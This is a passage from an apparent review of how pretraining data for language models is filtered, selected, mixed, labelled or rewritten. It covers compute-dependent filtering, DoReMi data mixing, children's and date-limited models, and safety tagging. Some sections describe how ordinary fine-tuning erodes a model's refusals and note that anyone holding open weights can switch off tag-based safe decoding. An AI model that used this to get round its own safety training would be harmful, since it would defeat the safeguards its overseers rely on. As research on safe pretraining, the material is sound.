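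The practical difficulty is the amount of computation required. With a model of a billion parameters, the raw crawl overtook a standard filter after about one pass when the collection had 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Larger collections therefore need larger models and much more computation. Mohri and colleagues project that the whole crawl, at 240 trillion tokens, would beat the filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times the largest training runs, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Filtering for quality is therefore still worthwhile for now. The projection is also a very long extrapolation, because their own collections were at least 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl.

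Even with unlimited computation, some text would do harm. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. The paper includes a simplified account of when a filter helps. Let p be the share of the relevant training text that gives the right answer to a question. Let r be the fraction of the wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of the right text that it keeps. After filtering, the share of right answers is

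p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × r)

A filter makes the data more accurate only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong text than of the correct text. Suppose 90% of the text is correct, and a filter keeps half of the correct text and a tenth of the wrong text. The share that is correct then rises to 98%. But a harsh filter that selects for polished style might keep 2% of the correct text and 5% of the wrong text, and the share would fall to 78%.

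Mohri and colleagues think the raw web is mostly right when it addresses a factual question at all. They searched it for documents related to examination questions and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by about twelve to one, which leaves a filter little to improve. The medical article from the 1950s is a harder case. On a treatment that doctors have since abandoned, old and new advice might be evenly split. If p were 50%, the same filter with an r of 0.2 would raise the share of right answers to 83%. But it would have to judge by date or content, because the old article is fluent and well organised and would pass most tests of style.

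This study included no post-training and did not measure toxicity. It gives a developer with a very large budget a reason to loosen quality filters, but it doesn't justify keeping instructions for making weapons.

### How much to keep as computation grows

Nobody can yet train a model with 10³⁰ operations, so the practical question is how strictly to filter at a given compute budget. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10²¹.

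At Apple, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web documents by their similarity to test questions. They then trained models of many sizes on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of the text, or on all of it. Small training runs did best with the top 3%, and larger ones did better with more. For a pool of lightly filtered web pages, they fitted this relationship:

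best share to keep, in percent = 0.006 × C^0.14

The fit for the best share, in percent, was 0.006 × C^0.14, where C is the number of operations. At 10²³ operations, C^0.14 is about 1,660, so the best share is about 10%. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies that share by about 1.4. For a second pool, which has fewer duplicates and includes text rewritten by a language model, the fit was 0.00004 × C^0.25, so each tenfold increase multiplies the share by about 1.8.

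| Operations | Lightly filtered web pages | Pool with rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 10²¹ | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| 10²² | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| 10²³ | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| 10²⁶ | 26% | 126% |

The last row shows that the formula can't be extrapolated that far, because it gives an impossible 126% of the corpus to keep. The runs used for these fits went up to about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so even the figures for 10²³ are extrapolations. For both pools, larger runs call for looser filters, but the share of data to keep differs by a factor of two, perhaps because the second pool contains less low-quality data to begin with.

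For the lightly filtered pages, the formula reaches 100% at about 1.4 × 10³⁰ operations. This is very close to the crossing point that Mohri and colleagues projected, but probably by coincidence. The full pool that Mizrahi and colleagues kept had already passed through basic filters, while Mohri and colleagues also put back what those filters removed. Raising the exponent from 0.14 to 0.15 would also make the estimate a hundred times smaller.

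The fits assume that a developer with more computation trains a larger model. Many developers instead train a fairly small model for a very long time, because it is cheaper to run. For a model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share changed much more slowly. Extending their fit to 15 trillion tokens gives a best share of about 13%, whereas the formula for growing models would give about 35% for the same computation. The computing budget alone therefore doesn't determine the right threshold.

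In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Apple, looked for the same pattern using an ordinary quality filter. They varied the model size, the length of training, the good examples and the tests. After allowing for random variation, they saw no clear trend in the best share of data to keep. They suspect that the other team's result depends on extrapolation.

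The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The training runs that Nait Saada and colleagues list range from about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to about 10²¹, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Over that range, the formula for lightly filtered pages predicts a rise from about 2.5% to 5%, which would be easy to miss in noisy results. The two teams also ranked documents differently. Larger models can probably use more of the web, but how much more is too uncertain to plan around.

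Nait Saada and colleagues partly support keeping more data. They conclude that quality filters work mainly by removing bad text at scale, and they advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. They also found that one classifier favoured short documents because its examples of good text happened to be short. Such a filter unintentionally removes long documents, and a developer may not notice until a product needs them.

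Strict filtering also leaves too little text. The top 10% of the pool with rewritten text is only 630 billion tokens, while developers now often train on 15 trillion or more. They can repeat the best text several times, as the Olmo 3 team did, but eventually they have to accept some lower-ranked text.

### Whether later training can undo what pretraining left

Keeping everything is safe only if the correction lasts. Further training can recover knowledge that post-training has hidden, and the research Li and colleagues drew on suggests the same is true of toxicity. Even well-meant fine-tuning can undo much of the correction. This is a problem for an argument based on unforeseen uses, because every new use may involve fine-tuning, and whoever does it may have to repeat the correction.

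The two bodies of evidence still seem to conflict. Models trained on data with dangerous biology filtered out still lacked that knowledge after heavy retraining, yet Li and colleagues got better behaviour by adding abusive text to the training data. They suggest that a model needs to learn about bad behaviour to avoid it. This can't be true of every topic, since Rathi and Radford trained models without medical text and could still teach them to refuse medical questions.

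O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, which would reconcile the results. A model can't work out a laboratory procedure without the few documents that describe it. But a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't require precise information. A model can be rude using ordinary words it learned from polite text, so removing rude documents doesn't remove the ability, and may even remove the examples from which the model would have learned to recognise rudeness.

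They offer some evidence for the part of this idea about tendencies. They took models that another project had trained on data with harmful text filtered out, and attacked them in several ways. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and putting several examples of bad answers in the prompt could still make them answer badly too.

The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is helpful, but many cases involve both. For example, racists often use coded phrases that look innocent to outsiders. Understanding such a phrase is knowledge, which a content moderator needs, while using it to insult people is a tendency. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a toxicity filter could remove the knowledge that the moderator needs and still leave much of the rudeness.

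The existing experiments can't show whether filters work better on knowledge than on tendencies, because they may simply work better on rare material than on common material. Specialised virology is knowledge but is also rare on the web, while rudeness is a tendency that is also common.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using four harmless targets:

| | Rare in the corpus | Common in the corpus |
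|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Rules of an obscure board game | Cookery |
| Tendency | Answering in rhyming insults | Everyday rudeness |

Researchers would train one model on the full corpus and four more, each on a corpus without one of the targets. They would use post-training to make the full model suppress each target in turn. Then they would retrain every model on the relevant text and count how many tokens it needed to recover the knowledge or the habit. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should have a large advantage over post-training for the board game and cookery, but little for either kind of insult. If the advantage depends on rarity instead, it should appear for the board game and the rhyming insults.

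Pretraining models the size of Li and colleagues' would take little compute. Each of their runs took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so five corpora with two runs each would need at most 1,920 processor-hours, less than a tenth of what Mohri and colleagues used. Models this small might not learn the rare targets well, in which case the test would need larger ones. If rarity proved decisive, developers deciding what to filter could roughly estimate how well a filter would hold up by counting the documents it removes.

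## The case for choosing data for a named purpose or community

If a text's appropriateness depends on its use, a developer can first decide what the model will do or whom it will serve, and then look for suitable text, such as tax law for a retirement adviser. People who hold this third view would do that instead of starting with a huge collection of web pages, as the arguments for removing text and for keeping it both do.

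### Why no corpus is neutral

Even a developer who keeps a whole web crawl has made a selection. Rogers adds that every such sample reflects how certain people speak and what they take for granted. A corpus of British English built only from London speakers would misrepresent the rest of the country, even if no one meant to exclude it. Linguists who compile national corpora therefore take great care to balance regions and genres. Most datasets for language models come with little information about whose language they contain.

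The choice of training data also affects people who had no part in it. Rogers notes that GPT-3, an early large language model, was producing 4.5 billion words a day by 2021. People pick up words and phrases from what they read, so the slant of a corpus can spread to people who read the model's output.

One objection to curating data is that nobody can say which values a corpus should reflect. Discrimination by skin tone, for example, is about race in the United States but about ethnicity, caste and class in India. Rogers accepts this as a reason not to impose one set of values on everyone, but not as a reason against curating. Developers should document whom and what a corpus represents, so that communities can compare products and press for changes.

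Rogers's argument shows that developers can't avoid selecting text, but not that they should select for one purpose rather than many. A developer could agree with all of it and still train on a broad, carefully documented web corpus.

### Text that a community contributes

Feldman and colleagues want people to contribute text willingly and communities to manage it as Wikipedia's volunteers manage articles, with written guidelines, a record of every change and a way to settle disputes. They expect the resulting corpora to be smaller than a web crawl but better organised. Developers could then train specialised models on different parts of the data, for particular languages, cultures or fields, and combine the models for broader coverage.

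They acknowledge that a dataset that excludes copyrighted text used without permission may be unable to match the size and quality of the large companies' datasets. Volunteers bring their own biases, and somebody has to decide who checks their work. There may also be far too much text to check by hand, and automated tools could introduce their own biases.

Their examples support only parts of the proposal. Forty volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali model that performs well. This shows that volunteers can share computing work, but not that they can agree on what belongs in a corpus. The French start-up Pleias released 500 billion words of text free of copyright, roughly a tenth of what Olmo 3 was trained on, but a company assembled that text rather than a community.

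Feldman and colleagues also worry about the cost of computing and cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. Small specialised models can cost far less to train. Kocur trained three models of historical Polish on one rented processor for about $104.

For a small community, a shortage of text may be the harder problem. By a common rule of thumb, efficient training needs about 20 tokens per parameter. The earlier hand-annotated corpus of Polish from 1830 to 1918 has about a million words, which Kocur estimates would support a model with only about 100,000 parameters. A community whose writing is mostly in archives and not digitised would have the same problem.

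### Finding text that resembles the task

A developer with a clear purpose can find suitable documents in an ordinary web crawl instead of collecting text from scratch. Mizrahi and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their method needs examples of the target task, and they used more than 14,000 questions from ten standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Almost all came from the tests' practice sets, not from the questions they later used for scoring.

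They first randomly sampled 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool. An existing model converted each document and each test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. For each question, they then ranked all the sampled documents from most to least similar.

A document's score was the best rank it received from any question. A page about photosynthesis that ranked third for one biology question would score very well, even if it ranked near the bottom for every other question. The team also tried averaging ranks across questions, which favours pages that are mildly relevant to everything. Models trained on that selection averaged 58.2% on the ten tests, compared with 62.2% for models trained on the best-rank selection.

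Comparing billions of documents with every question would take too much computation, so the team trained a small, fast classifier to recognise documents in the top tenth of the sample. They ran it over the whole pool and usually kept the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

They trained more than 500 models of different sizes on text selected in different ways, and compared their method with a standard quality filter whose good examples were similar to Olmo 3's. Their method reached the same scores as the filter with about 55% of the computation on lightly filtered web pages, and about 40% on the pool with rewritten text. A larger experiment used models with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the lightly filtered pages. Models averaged 66.5% on the ten tests with the new method, 64.8% with the standard filter, and 63.3% with no further filtering.

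### What a wrong guess costs

Mizrahi and colleagues also selected text for one test at a time, using 7-billion-parameter models and a tenth as much training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The general exam is the 57-subject one used in the 4chan experiment, where guessing would score 25%.

| Text selected for | General exam | Trivia | Everyday physical problems | Average of all ten tests |
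|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam | 53.0 | 25.3 | 74.1 | 56.9 |
| Trivia | 42.2 | 48.8 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| Everyday physical problems | 27.0 | 17.3 | 82.6 | 53.5 |
| All ten tests | 48.9 | 40.4 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

Each specialised selection did best on its own test. But the model trained on text resembling everyday physical problems, such as how to use household objects, barely beat guessing on the general exam. A poor choice of target can also be worse than no target. The model trained on web pages resembling computer code averaged 52.3% on the ten tests, compared with 56.0% for the model trained on text without further filtering.

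Even targeting all ten tests lowered scores on other tests. When the team tried the larger models on 39 other tests, the model with text selected for the original ten scored 44.2%, 2.1 points below the standard filter's 46.3%. On the original ten, it had scored 1.7 points above the standard filter.

These figures allow a rough calculation of when to specialise. Let p be the chance that the eventual use resembles the ten tests rather than the other 39. Specialising pays when

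p × 1.7 > (1 − p) × 2.1

which is true when p is above about 55%. This treats a point on one set of tests as worth the same as a point on the other, which no real developer would quite believe. But it suggests that a developer needs to be only moderately confident about the use before this kind of specialising makes sense. The price of being wrong about the use of abusive or dangerous text could be much higher than two points on a test.

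The team also tried selecting text for the 39 varied tests. The resulting model scored 46.4% on them and 65.0% on the original ten, almost the same as the standard filter on both. On the pool with rewritten text, selecting for the 39 tests beat the standard filter by 0.7 points on the original ten. Adding targets helped only after the first five, and performance was still rising as the number approached 39. A developer without a single purpose in mind can therefore select data for many, but gives up most of the gain from specialising.

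The experiment covered only English text and didn't measure whether the differences remain after post-training. It also depends on having a test of how well a model serves the purpose. A trivia game comes with thousands of questions and answers, but there is no comparable test of whether a bedtime story is gentle, funny and right for a four-year-old.

### Hedging when the purpose is unknown

Developers of foundation models often can't name the purpose. They can instead choose a data mixture that keeps the model from falling far behind on any type of text. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to find such a mixture without knowing the downstream uses.

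One data mixture might leave a model 0.1 behind on news and 0.5 behind on poetry, while another leaves it 0.35 behind on both. The first has the smaller average gap, 0.3 against 0.35. But a developer who doesn't know whether users will want news or poetry may prefer the second, because its largest gap is smaller.

Xie and colleagues begin by training a small reference model on an ordinary mixture. They then train a second small model and, for each source of text (a "domain"), calculate

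shortfall = second model's prediction error − reference model's prediction error

Each domain i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The aim is to find

the minimum over models of the maximum over weights of: sum of wᵢ × shortfallᵢ

The maximum comes from putting all the weight on the domain with the largest shortfall, so the formula asks for the model whose worst shortfall is smallest. In practice the weights move gradually. After each training step,

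new wᵢ = old wᵢ × e^(shortfallᵢ), divided by the total so that the weights again add up to 1

When the second model lags on a domain, that domain gains weight, and the model trains more on it in the next step. At the end, the developer averages the weights over all the steps, discards both small models, and trains the large model on text drawn in those proportions.

Suppose the two domains are news and poems, each starting with half the weight. The reference model's error is 3.0 on news and 5.0 on poems, and the second model's is 3.4 and 5.1. The shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.1. The new weight for news is

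(0.5 × e^0.4) ÷ (0.5 × e^0.4 + 0.5 × e^0.1) = 0.746 ÷ 1.299 = 57.4%

The table continues the example with invented shortfalls for two more steps. It leaves out a tiny adjustment that keeps every weight above zero.

| Step | Shortfall on news | Shortfall on poems | Weight of news | Weight of poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 57.4% | 42.6% |

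By the third step, the model has fallen further behind on poems, so their weight starts to rise again. Averaging the weights over the three steps gives a mixture of about 58% news and 42% poems.

News gains weight here even though the model makes larger errors on poems. Poems are hard for any model to predict, so a large error doesn't mean that more poems would help much. When Xie and colleagues used the raw error instead of the shortfall, the resulting model did worse in all 22 domains they measured than one trained on the default mixture.

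The paper's main experiment used small models with 280 million parameters to choose a data mixture for a model with 8 billion. This added 8% to the compute needed to train the large model. On the Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, the new mixture raised average accuracy on five tests from the default mixture's 20.0% to 26.6%. The model reached the default mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. On another collection, with eight domains, a second round of the method did about as well as a mixture that other researchers had tuned using the test tasks. This result is the best evidence in the paper that a developer doesn't need a named purpose.

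The share of general web pages in the mixture rose from 11% to 61%, while full-text medical papers fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model still predicted medical papers better than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of text that is very easy or very hard to predict, and that training on text between those extremes also improves its predictions on both.

But repeating the search with 1-billion-parameter models produced a mixture with only 12% general web pages, and with 15% medical abstracts instead of 1%. Average accuracy with that mixture was 22.4%, which beats the default but loses most of the gain. This leaves it unclear which mixture a developer hoping to serve hospitals should use.

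The method protects against poor prediction only for the types of text already in the collection, so it can't protect a use that resembles none of them. It also treats better prediction of any text as an improvement. If abusive forum posts were one of those types and the model predicted them relatively poorly, the method would add more of them to the training data.

### What replaced the hedge

Later tests of DoReMi have been mixed. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that no existing method for choosing mixtures consistently beat drawing equal amounts from each group of text. *DataFlex* (2026) reports a slight improvement over natural proportions for a model with 3 billion parameters. The model's score on the general exam rose from 25.2% to 25.6%, but both scores are close to what guessing would achieve, so a small drop in prediction error is the more reliable sign of improvement.

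More worryingly, the same tests suggest that DoReMi favours domains with plenty of text. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models trained with DoReMi predicted text better overall than those trained with equal sampling, but did worse on rare kinds of text. A hedge should protect whatever a developer might otherwise neglect, so this is a serious weakness if these results hold up.

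The method is also awkward to use. A large model usually sees each document only once, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that the domain weights can then swing widely. The developer may have to process much of the corpus before the weights settle. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that a developer who adds a domain or changes the model's design must repeat the whole search.

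Many developers now set their data mixture as the Olmo 3 team did, by using a batch of tiny models to predict which proportions will work best. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and recommends about three tiny models for each domain, so a corpus with 24 topics needs 75, each with 30 million parameters. When the developer adds or revises a domain, the method keeps the old proportions among the unaffected domains and recalculates the rest. Over five such updates, this kept 95% of the benefit of recalculating the whole mixture each time and used 74% fewer tiny models.

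However, this approach minimises the average error on 52 named tests of mathematics, code and common-sense questions, so it no longer hedges against an unknown purpose. A task that resembles none of these tests has no influence on the mixture.

*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) also protects the worst case, but among named tasks. Every hundred training steps, the method gives more weight to the tasks whose error is shrinking most slowly, relative to its size, and then to the sources of text that help with them. On six reasoning tests, it did better than the alternatives it was compared with. *RegMix-D* (2026), which changes the mixture during training, aims to predict general web pages well and leaves objectives without a specific target to future work. Researchers have mostly made progress on mixtures by assuming a purpose, so developers without one still lack a dependable method.

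### Models for children

Children are an obvious community to choose data for, since so much ordinary web text is unsuitable for them. *KidLM* (2024) took RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and continued its pretraining on a corpus for children. The usual method hides 15% of the words at random. A second version, KidLM+, hides different kinds of words at different rates to make better use of a small corpus. For example, it hides words on a list of 2,807 simple words 20% of the time, so the model gets more practice with the vocabulary children use.

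The main weakness is that RoBERTa had already been trained on a large amount of text for adults, and further training on children's text doesn't reliably erase what it learned. A model that fills in blanks is also poorly suited to writing stories, though it could help a writer or a teacher find a simpler word.

LittleLearner doesn't have the first problem, because Li, Zeller and colleagues trained it from scratch, but it made up an answer about Schrödinger's cat instead of responding "I don't know". A model trained on difficult subjects that can simplify or suggest asking an adult when appropriate would probably serve a curious child better.

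"For children" is also a vague purpose. A five-year-old and a twelve-year-old need different vocabulary, and their parents may disagree about which subjects are suitable. Choosing text by reading level settles the question of vocabulary but not which subjects to include.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

A date gives a much clearer rule for choosing text. Some historians specifically want outdated language. Kocur's survey of earlier work covers several models trained on text chosen by date, including some for economists who want to test forecasts with models that haven't been trained on later text. The table compares some of these models with Kocur's own.

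| Model | Parameters | Training text | Where the text stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX (Kocur) | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | 1918 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 16 million to 1.2 billion | London English from 1800 onwards | 1875 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | Before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
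| TiMaGPT | About 124 million | Wikipedia and news | 2011 to 2022, depending on the version |

Even Ranke-4B's 80 billion training tokens are about one-seventieth of the text used for Olmo 3. TypewriterLM has only about seven tokens per parameter, well below the rule of thumb of 20. Nobody can write more nineteenth-century text now, so these models will probably remain weak by modern standards.

Kocur tested whether the date limit worked by measuring how well each model predicted certain words in old-fashioned sentences. Scores are in bits per byte of text, and lower scores mean better predictions. The largest Wieszcz-XIX model scored 0.89 on words from the period and 3.95 on words from after 1918. Bielik, a modern Polish model more than four times the size, scored 1.39 and 1.26. Kocur had used some of the later words to find and remove modern documents, which could have made the test too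 easy. But the result was almost the same for later words not used in the filtering, such as "penicillin" and "laser".

When Kocur asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the model gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating it as a union of royal houses. These answers would be terrible in a homework app, but they suggest that the model lacks information about later events, as a historian needs it to.

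Making the corpus fit its date was hard because library catalogues contain wrong dates and modern editions of old books come with new introductions and copyright notices. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, mostly for signs of later text, and estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of what remains is still too recent. Scanning caused more damage. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages by hand but could not repair nine of them, often because the scanning software had mixed lines from neighbouring newspaper columns.

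The corpus is also a narrower sample than its dates suggest. About 79% of the text came from the Jagiellonian Digital Library, and 94% of the scanned documents were issues of periodicals. A historian might assume the model represents nineteenth-century Poland, when it is closer to representing the newspapers that one library chose to scan. Rogers's point about samples still applies when data is chosen for a named purpose.

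The models learned the period's prejudices along with its language. Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group, and 12.4% of its continuations mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of those 320 continuations and judged three to be prejudiced, too few to give a reliable rate.

Kocur advises against offering the model to the public as an interactive system without a filter and a clear explanation of what it is. But the weights are free to download, so someone could still ignore that advice and build the model into a chatbot for schoolchildren.

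## The case for keeping the text but labelling or rewriting it

People who favour labels would keep a text, record what is troubling about it, and let whoever knows the later use decide what to do with it. Deleting the text makes that decision for every later use. In the invented example of the abusive forum posts, a label that worked perfectly would give a curator the benefit of separate corpora while keeping only one.

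A developer can write labels into the training text so that the model learns which kind of text each label goes with, and a user can later ask for that kind or avoid it. Developers can also publish labels alongside a dataset. The model isn't trained on these labels, but other developers can use them to filter the text. Some researchers rewrite harmful text to keep its information and add an explanation, a method they call recontextualisation.

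### Labels in the training text

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested an early version of this idea. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective, a widely used online classifier. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or more. Their first method, MEDA, put "toxicity: 0.5" in front of most of these samples and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of half the cleanest ones. Their second method, INST, used plain sentences instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Most samples carried no label under either method, so the models also learned from ordinary text.

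The team then gave each model about 100,000 unfinished sentences, generated 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one was toxic. With a "non-toxic" instruction in front of the sentence, INST reduced this figure by 61% compared with a model trained on unlabelled text. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones reduced it by 17%. Without the instruction, INST's reduction was roughly 7%, so a user who doesn't know to add it would be better off with the filtered model.

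Simple labels worked better than precise ones. When Prabhumoye and colleagues gave a small model scores to two decimal places, the reduction was 7%, compared with 36% for the two rounded scores. The model probably needs to see the same label many times to learn what the label goes with.

The evidence that labelled text also helps a model recognise abuse is weaker. On four tests of detecting offensive text, INST did 1.3% better than the unlabelled model, while the filter did 2.5% better. The filter did well partly because the team replaced the documents it removed. When they deleted the toxic documents without replacing them, detection became 8% worse. With the largest models (8.3 billion parameters), INST did slightly better than the filter.

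The same labels let a user ask for toxic text as easily as non-toxic text. This may help a novelist write a convincing villain, but it is also a risk, especially with an open-weight model. The labels also repeat the classifier's mistakes, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective has shown bias against marginalised communities and that its scores can change when its makers update it.

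### A tag for unsafe passages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) with two classifiers and used the higher score. They then inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at a random 5% of positions in passages they judged unsafe, and never in safe passages. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it assigns to the tag becomes an estimate of how unsafe the preceding text is.

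A program can use this estimate while the model generates text. It keeps several candidate continuations, extends each by one token, and calculates how likely the tag is to come next. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the rest. The table uses invented numbers to show one step in which the program keeps two candidates.

| Next word after "To get back at my neighbour, I will" | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag comes next | Decision |
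|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 30% | 40% | Drop |
| talk | 25% | 1% | Keep |
| write | 20% | 2% | Keep |
| burn | 15% | 35% | Drop |

An ordinary search would have kept "poison" and "talk". Because the program always drops half the candidates, it will discard good continuations of a harmless prompt and keep some harmful ones when every candidate is harmful.

This program suits a developer who doesn't know the later uses, because it can be turned on for some products, such as a children's storyteller, and left off for others, such as a crime writer's assistant. A moderator might also use the tag's probability to detect abuse, though that would need its own test.

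### What rewriting, refusals and tags each added

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the corpus. They had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, and turn text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also turned such refusals into "moral education", short articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

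All the models then went through nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Finally, the team fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, as a well-meaning company might, and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Training text | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
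| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with tags and the matching search | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text complied most often. This fits the suggestion by Li, Chen and colleagues that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. Adding rewritten text lowered the compliance rate by 10.2 points, adding refusals lowered it by a further 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by 5.1. Moral education was the smallest of the three gains by Maini and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as the largest.

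Before the mathematics training, all the models seemed about equally safe. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed the difference, which appeared when somebody adapted the model to a new use.

The last step, from 20% to about 8%, depends on the search program as well as the tags. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the program off, just as they can with steering. The comparison also has no model trained only on raw text with tags, so it doesn't show whether labels would be enough without rewriting. Putting the tags into post-training instead of pretraining gave a rate of about 30%. That seems to favour early labels, but the model used for comparison appears to have had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education too.

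It is less clear how much knowledge rewriting preserves. On nine standard tests, the model trained on raw text averaged 42.8%, the one trained only on the safest text 42.7%, and the one with rewriting, refusals and moral education 42.9%. Deleting the less safe text therefore barely lowered the average score. On trivia questions alone, the model trained only on the safest text scored 34.6%, slightly higher than the 33.3% for the model with all three additions.

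Some of the same researchers found the opposite on trivia in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, and varied when the rewritten text, refusals and tags first appeared. A model that had them from the start answered 12.7% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for one that saw only safe text. Both scores are low, and the two studies together don't settle the question.

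The follow-up also found that the best time to introduce the new text depends on how a product generates its answers. With ordinary generation, base models were safest when the first 20% or 60% of training used only safe text. With the tag-based search, they were safest when the tags were present from the beginning, although these models refused slightly more harmless requests. Tagging therefore lets a developer postpone only part of the decision, because the schedule has to be chosen during pretraining, without knowing which method later products will use.

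Sam and colleagues offer some support for tagging early. The earlier the tags appeared, the more easily a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text using the model's internal signals. Models that saw only safe text were again the least safe straight after pretraining. This is not an independent confirmation, because the team, design and rewritten data overlap heavily with those of the original study.

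### A postcard rewritten for a child

An example from Maini and colleagues shows what rewriting can gain and lose. The original is a caption from an online image gallery for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground. It adds that lynching postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States.

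In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that the postcard shows lynchings, a painful part of the country's history, and connects them to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

The published part of the conversation omits the city, the year, the number of victims, the fact that they were Black, and the souvenirs. Some of these details may appear in the unpublished part. The rewriting also adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

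For a child, the rewriting is clearly better. The caption doesn't explain what a lynching was or why anyone would do such a thing, and a homework app that answered like the parent would work well. But the rewriting loses the sentence most valuable to a historian. If people bought pictures of a murder as souvenirs, many of their neighbours must have approved of it or at least tolerated it. The parent's remark that some people "did very hurtful things" hides this. The rewriting also doesn't help a moderator much, because people who post such pictures to frighten others won't write like a kind parent.

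The caption describes an atrocity in plain language, as a history textbook would, and isn't abusive. Rewriting it makes sense only if the subject itself is the problem, and that depends on the audience.

The children's voice in this example comes from the instructions that Maini and colleagues publish, which ask for a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, an inspirational talk, a conversation with a parent, a chat between friends or a children's video. All are for middle-school pupils, who are roughly 11 to 14 years old. Most of the instructions also require every sentence to be harmless when read out of context. The resulting dataset has more than 100 billion tokens. A model trained on that much text in this voice might answer a nurse's question about overdoses in language meant for a twelve-year-old. The team tested safety, knowledge and helpfulness, but not tone.

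The rewriting model also often skipped important details under early versions of the instructions, which the team revised repeatedly. They settled on a model with 8 billion parameters, partly for its speed. A stronger model and some instructions to rewrite for adult readers would probably help. A developer can also keep the original text with the rewrite, so that a later team building for historians can train on the original and a team building for children can train on the rewrite.

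### The norms inside a score

The scoring rules determine which texts stay in their original form for training, and they involve many debatable judgements. A text scores 1 point for a mild swear word or a mention of alcohol, and 2 for mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer. An ordinary article about pensions could therefore be rewritten as a lesson for schoolchildren, which would be of little use to someone building a retirement adviser.

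The rules also include a worked example, a statement that the government is corrupt and should be overthrown. It scores 4, so it would become a conversation in which the assistant refuses. Someone living under a dictatorship might reasonably want a different rule.

Combining so many concerns in one number also makes the label less useful to others. A text might score 2 for an insult, a passing reference to religion or a tip about savings. The scoring model also had to give a short reason, such as "financial advice", and a later developer would probably learn more from the reason than from the score.

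Automatic labellers also make obvious mistakes. One model that Maini and colleagues tried gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation. Another gave Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for illegal activity. The two classifiers the team eventually combined still marked some harmless text as unsafe, because the team cared more about catching everything harmful. Someone can correct a wrong label in a published dataset, but correcting a model that has already learned from it takes more training.

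### Adding good examples instead of deleting bad ones

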